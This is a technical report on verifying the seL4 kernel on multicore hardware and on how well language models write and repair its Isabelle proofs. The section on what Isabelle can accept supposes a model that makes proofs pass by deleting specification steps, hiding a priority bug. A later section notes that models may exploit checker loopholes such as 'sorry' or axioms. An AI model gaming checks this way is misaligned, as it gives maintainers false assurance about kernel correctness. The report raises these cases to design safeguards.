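On SMP seL4, a program can call a server on another core through an ordinary endpoint. A multikernel has no endpoint that spans two kernels, so user programs have to relay the call between cores. In one approach described in the forum thread, the client calls a proxy on its own core, which writes the request to shared memory and signals the other core. A second proxy there calls the server and returns the answer.

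This adds work and can weaken security. If one proxy handled all the servers on a core, it would have access to all of them, so the participant recommends a separate proxy for each server. For new systems, the participant prefers message queues, which don't make the client wait for each answer. The loss of cross-core calls is less serious because they are slow on SMP seL4 too.

McLeod expects the restrictions to matter less for systems with a fixed set of components, because the developer decides beforehand where each one runs. A participant in another forum thread, *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels*, expects Microkit users not to notice the change once Microkit supports multikernels.

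Moving a running thread is harder because its thread control block and capabilities belong to one kernel, and another kernel cannot take them over. User programs would have to create a new thread on the other core, copy the old one's state and memory, and set up equivalent capabilities. Systems may need to move threads so that they can switch cores off to save energy or limit heat. In 2025, Heiser announced work at UNSW on kernel support for switching cores on and off and for the thread migration this requires.

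The multikernel could also be a step towards a verified kernel with more sharing. McLeod proposes adding, in order, a common domain scheduler, a common kernel address space, more scalable notifications, other shared resources and finally general SMP. Each step would bring back some of the concurrency that the static design removes. The forum participant, by contrast, believes SMP seL4 "will never be verified".

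### Large servers

Neutrality's Atoll hypervisor is meant to isolate customers' virtual machines from one another on cloud servers. These servers can have hundreds of cores and terabytes of memory, far more than most seL4 systems. After a year of intensive development, Cock reported that some limits of static partitioning were easy to work around, some took more effort, and others might require changes to seL4.

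Starting the system is one of the difficulties. On Arm, the seL4 build tools read the memory layout from a hardware description when they compile the kernel, but a server's firmware provides this layout only when the machine starts. The firmware's layout also covers the whole machine's memory and does not specify which part each kernel should have or which parts programs on different cores should share.

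Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality proposed a solution at the 2026 summit. A separate program would run before the kernels, divide up the machine and give each kernel a map of its resources. The kernels would no longer decide at start-up which memory to use or which capabilities to create. Developers could also name shared memory regions in a capDL description, and the first user program would use these names to find and hand out the right capabilities.

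The proposal would help the proof by defining more clearly what state a kernel expects when it starts. The check that the resource maps are disjoint would still be needed, but it would move to the program that runs first. Schwyn suggests supplying default versions of this program that reproduce the current behaviour, so existing systems could change over gradually.

### One kernel core for all the others

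Scott Brookes and colleagues at Riverside Research, a US non-profit organisation, propose keeping a single kernel and running it on only one core. Their prototype for x86, called Single Kernel Multicore seL4, has three basic functions:

- Programs on the other cores run in address spaces that do not contain the kernel.
- When one of these programs makes a system call, its core forwards the request to the kernel core.
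- The kernel's scheduler chooses which program each of the other cores runs.

Only one core runs the main kernel, so kernel calls cannot overlap and the kernel needs no big lock. Unlike a multikernel, this design also keeps all threads and memory under one kernel, which should make it easier to move threads between cores.

However, programs still run on other cores while the kernel is working. The kernel must stop a remote thread before deleting it, and it must remove old address translations from the other cores' caches. The existing proof assumes a single current thread, whereas this kernel must track one per core. The code that forwards system calls would also need its own proof.

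Performance could also suffer, because every call from another core has to wait its turn at the kernel core. On the x86 server that Elphinstone and colleagues tested, fetching data from another core's private cache took over 100 cycles, even within one processor. A request and its answer could therefore add more than 200 cycles to a call that normally takes a few hundred. Riverside's abstract gives no measurements, and it describes its proof plan as a "preliminary design idea" on which the team wanted comments.

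## Can AI systems take over the repair and porting of these proofs?

Almost every repair and port so far has needed specialists in Isabelle and seL4, and a lack of funding for them delayed several proofs for years. Large language models can now write machine-checked proofs, and Isabelle rejects a faulty step whether a person or a model wrote it. In tests on seL4, models have re-proved many of the shorter lemmas. Updating a proof after a kernel change is a different task, but work on other software in 2026 suggests that models could do much of it.

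### Selene

*Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024) uses the seL4 proofs to test language models. The authors extracted 5,464 lemmas from the repository and tested models on a sample of 340. The model received each lemma's statement, with five other lemmas and their proofs as examples, and had to write a complete proof. A proof counted if Isabelle accepted it and it contained neither "sorry" nor "oops", a command that abandons a proof.

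Checking one answer in the normal build could take tens of minutes, because Isabelle also had to process the lemma's dependencies. The researchers built those dependencies once, stored the result and checked each lemma separately, which cut the checking time to about a third.

The table shows how many lemmas GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, proved within five attempts.

| Human proof | Lemmas tested | Proved by GPT-4 |
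|---|---|---|
| Script of 1 line | 139 | 72 (52%) |
| Script of 2–6 lines | 104 | 13 (13%) |
| Script of 7–20 lines | 59 | 1 (2%) |
| Structured proof | 38 | 6 (16%) |

Long dependency chains were one reason for the failures. A lemma about the abstract invariants can draw on hundreds or thousands of definitions and earlier lemmas, and GPT-4 had to guess their names. Of its 81 failed first attempts at one-line proofs, 38 used names that seL4 does not define. When the researchers supplied the opening lines of the facts used in the human proof, the number of such errors fell to 16. But the success rate rose only from 42% to 53%, because many attempts still failed with the right facts.

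The style of the proofs added to the difficulty. Most seL4 proofs are plain scripts, so the text a model learns from omits the goals an engineer sees on screen after each command. GPT-4 did better on structured proofs than on scripts of similar length, although both groups are small.

Selene left out proofs longer than 20 lines. It also left out lemmas inside locales, the Isabelle contexts that the arch-split relies on, so it covered little of the architecture-specific material that a port has to replace.

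### Searching one step at a time

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, gave the model the missing goals. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on 181,887 examples from seL4, each pairing a goal with the next step that a person took. Their system then searches for a proof as follows:

1. The model reads the current goal and proposes 128 possible next steps.
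2. Isabelle tries each of them. If a step cites a lemma that does not exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names and tries again.
3. The system discards duplicate goals and any goal for which it finds a counterexample.
4. It continues from the goals that the model rates as most promising.
5. If the search fails, it passes the 16 best goals to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls external automatic provers.

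Step 3 saves a lot of work. For one lemma about signed overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% of them led to duplicate goals, and about half of the remaining goals had counterexamples.

The system proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of those tested, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. However, the human proofs of these theorems account for only 36.2% of the proof lines in the test. The success rate fell to about 20% for proofs longer than ten lines, which contain much of the work a maintainer would want to hand over.

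He and colleagues also estimate that the system reduces expert effort by 71.1%. They simulated this by giving the system the beginning of a human proof and having it finish the rest. The simulation gives short and long theorems equal weight, and the opening lines of a correct proof may already contain its main idea.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another small model to write a whole proof at once, with an explanation of each step. Their system, AutoReal, proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (52%) with up to 256 attempts each, and 37% with up to five. For each theorem, the researchers gave it the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. Among categories with more than one theorem, it did worst on the C refinement proof, where it proved 13 of 46. The proofs it found were short, with about two commands each.

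Both systems use small models. He et al. also tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, on one lemma about swapping two capabilities. The human proof of this lemma has three steps. Both models misused `wp` and cited lemmas that do not exist, and several rounds of error messages did not help.

One lemma and about a minute of reasoning are weak evidence of what leading models can do, especially a year later. Donaldson considers the best models of late 2025 a "step change" in formal proof. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used. The success rates on seL4 are therefore probably well below what current models could achieve.

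### From old lemmas to broken proofs

In all these tests, the statement was true and the lemmas needed to prove it already existed. After a kernel change, an engineer doesn't know whether a lemma whose proof fails is still true. With reply capabilities, for example, the team had to weaken some invariants as well as repair proof scripts. *PROMISE* (2026), which tests another search method on 223 seL4 theorems, adds that generated proofs must remain valid as the codebase changes.

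Repair is easier in other respects, since the engineer has the old script, the code change and an error message. In the Selene tests, giving GPT-4 one error message raised its success on one-line proofs from 42% to 53%, but did not help with proofs of 7 to 20 lines. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a longer feedback loop for Isabelle and applies it to verifying a consensus protocol. A model writes a proof, Sledgehammer tries to fill in the lines that fail, and the model receives the errors that remain.

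A project outside seL4 is closer to everyday maintenance. A presentation by Lean (2026), the organisation behind the Lean proof assistant, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. Anthropic's model Claude repaired proofs, extended existing patterns to new cases and handled routine proofs that an operation preserves a property. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls took two days.

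The Move proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. If that estimate is right, Claude made the work four to five times faster. A similar division of labour seems possible for seL4, because much of its proof also shows that operations preserve invariants. But Sergey was writing a new proof of his own, whereas a seL4 repair has to fit more than a million lines written by many people.

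According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel AI coding agents have also ported a large proof, moving CompCert, the verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. They had a finished proof to follow, as the AArch64 port of seL4 had the RISC-V files. But they translated a proof about an unchanged compiler into a new language, whereas a seL4 port must adapt the proof, in the same language, to a changed kernel and different hardware.

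The history of l4v could provide a more direct test. Researchers could give a model the repository from before a kernel change, such as the new capability of July 2025, together with the changed C code and specification. The model would have to make all the proofs pass on every architecture. Researchers could then compare its repairs with the ones the team made.

### Signal and 123 libraries

The largest AI-written verifications of autumn 2026 were new proofs about compiled code. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified core protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, in "over three million lines" of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the length at about 6.5 million lines, citing the accompanying paper.

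The proof covers a small command-line program, compiled for AArch64, that uses Signal's library to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. Under stated assumptions about the cryptography, it shows, among other things, that messages stay confidential and authentic. It covers only part of the library and excludes key generation. The work took four weeks. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into test programs, and the system proved that each one violated a security theorem.

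Lean checked the generated proof against about 26,000 lines of security specifications and definitions of what AArch64 instructions do. People have to trust or review these lines, because an error in them could make a correct proof misleading. The proof itself is about 250 times as long. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The properties probably generalise existing tests, because the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with random inputs, and one chapter is titled "Turning tests into proofs".

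The published sizes for this project differ widely. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives "a billion lines of Rocq", another proof assistant. Even the lower figure averages about 1.5 million lines per library, roughly the size of the whole seL4 proof base.

These projects show that models can produce very large proofs about real machine code in weeks. But the agents could choose the structure of their own proofs, and the code could stay fixed while they worked. Selected security properties are also narrower than functional correctness.

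The Signal proof may still be useful to seL4, which has no binary verification for AArch64. DeepMind has released its materials, including a formal description of AArch64 instructions. That description is in Lean, so someone would have to translate it or find a way to connect it to the Isabelle proofs.

### What Isabelle can accept from a model

The seL4 project's rule for kernel changes would already work for proof repairs written by a model, because the project's servers run the same check on every proof script.

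If the statement of a lemma stays the same, nobody has to review a new proof script to know that the lemma is true. Changes to intermediate lemmas are also fairly safe. Suppose a model can't prove {P} f {Q} and replaces P with a condition that never holds. The new lemma is true but useless, because any proof that relies on it must now establish that condition, and the build fails there.

No later proof detects such a change in the specifications or the final theorem. If a programmer accidentally made the function that sets a thread's priority do nothing, the C proof would fail. A model told only to make the proofs pass could then delete the corresponding steps from the Haskell prototype, and the C proof would succeed again. The design-level proof could succeed too, because the 2009 abstract specification has no scheduling policy and a function that does nothing cannot break an invariant.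 Both refinement proofs would then hold for a kernel that ignores every request to change a priority.

Under the later deterministic specification, the model could get the same fault past the proofs only by editing the specification too. A reviewer who reads every change to the specification would have a good chance of noticing.

| What the model changes | What Isabelle can confirm | What a person must judge |
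|---|---|---|
| Proof script | the same statement is still true | whether the script is short and fast enough |
| Invariant | every kernel operation preserves it | whether the unverified start-up code establishes it |
| Abstract specification | the C code does only what it allows | whether users want that behaviour |
| Machine model | the proofs hold for this model | whether the processor behaves this way |
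| Assumption | which results follow from it | whether it is true |
| Final theorem | the new statement is true | whether it still promises what users rely on |

People have missed errors of this kind too, such as the wrong definition of `setCurrentPD` and the timer fault on AArch64.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that because proofs now take less effort, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion. In the original seL4 project, the specifications took about a twentieth as much effort as the refinement proofs. If a port divides the work similarly, most of it is in the proofs, which Isabelle can check.

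Engineers often discover errors in the code or specification while working on a proof, as happened with virtual processors on 32-bit Arm. If a model does the proving, it has to report such problems, and someone who understands the kernel has to decide whether the code, the specification or the invariant is wrong.

### Loopholes and faults in the checker

A file can also pass without proving what it appears to prove. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of online tools for Lean, explains that new axioms, notation and proof commands create many opportunities for this. Its proof checker therefore rejects every axiom except three standard ones. For speed, it doesn't recheck everything from scratch, so a file could still use Lean's programming features to insert an unchecked result, though slower tools guard against that.

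Isabelle needs similar precautions, because a file can declare an axiom or use the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. AutoReal used the December 2025 release of Isabelle for some of its tests outside seL4. The default ban on "sorry" had stopped working in that release, but AutoReal had its own rule against placeholders, so the fault should not have affected its results. An automatic repair service for seL4 would also need such a rule and a list of permitted axioms.

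In 2026 Lean's developers also had to deal with a soundness bug, a fault that can let a proof checker accept a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, calls a Lean check an important signal but recommends further tests if an AI wrote the code. In many cases, including the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, nobody had systematically run those tests.

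The Lean bug does not affect Isabelle, which has a different core. But a model that tries thousands of scripts is more likely than a person to run into a flaw in any checker. Training that rewards a model whenever the checker accepts a proof can increase this risk. Running a second, independent checker on Isabelle's output would make sense for the final seL4 theorems.

### The upkeep of very long proofs

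Even a correct generated proof can take a lot of work to maintain. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 440 lines per theorem. The Isabelle projects that Matichuk and colleagues studied, mostly parts of seL4, had about 14 lines of proof per lemma. The two counts may not include the same things, but the difference is large.

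Suppose a model ported the seL4 proof to a new architecture and made it ten times as long as a human version. If checking time grew in proportion, a three-hour run would take 30 hours, and any later change to the shared code could require another run. Engineers would also find it harder to work out why a proof had failed, which they need to know because the cause may be a kernel bug.

The team could instead discard the generated scripts and have a model write new ones after each change, much as it reruns the solvers for binary verification. This would be practical only if generating new scripts were reliable and took less effort than repairing the old ones. The specifications and theorem statements would still have to be short enough for people to read.

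Generated proofs don't have to be long, at least for easy lemmas. AutoReal's successful proofs used an average of 6.0 methods, lemmas and definitions, compared with 6.1 in the human versions. The maintainers could require models to follow the repository's conventions, such as citing `bit_sizes` instead of individual definitions. They could also reject scripts that pass but are too slow or depend on numbers specific to one board.
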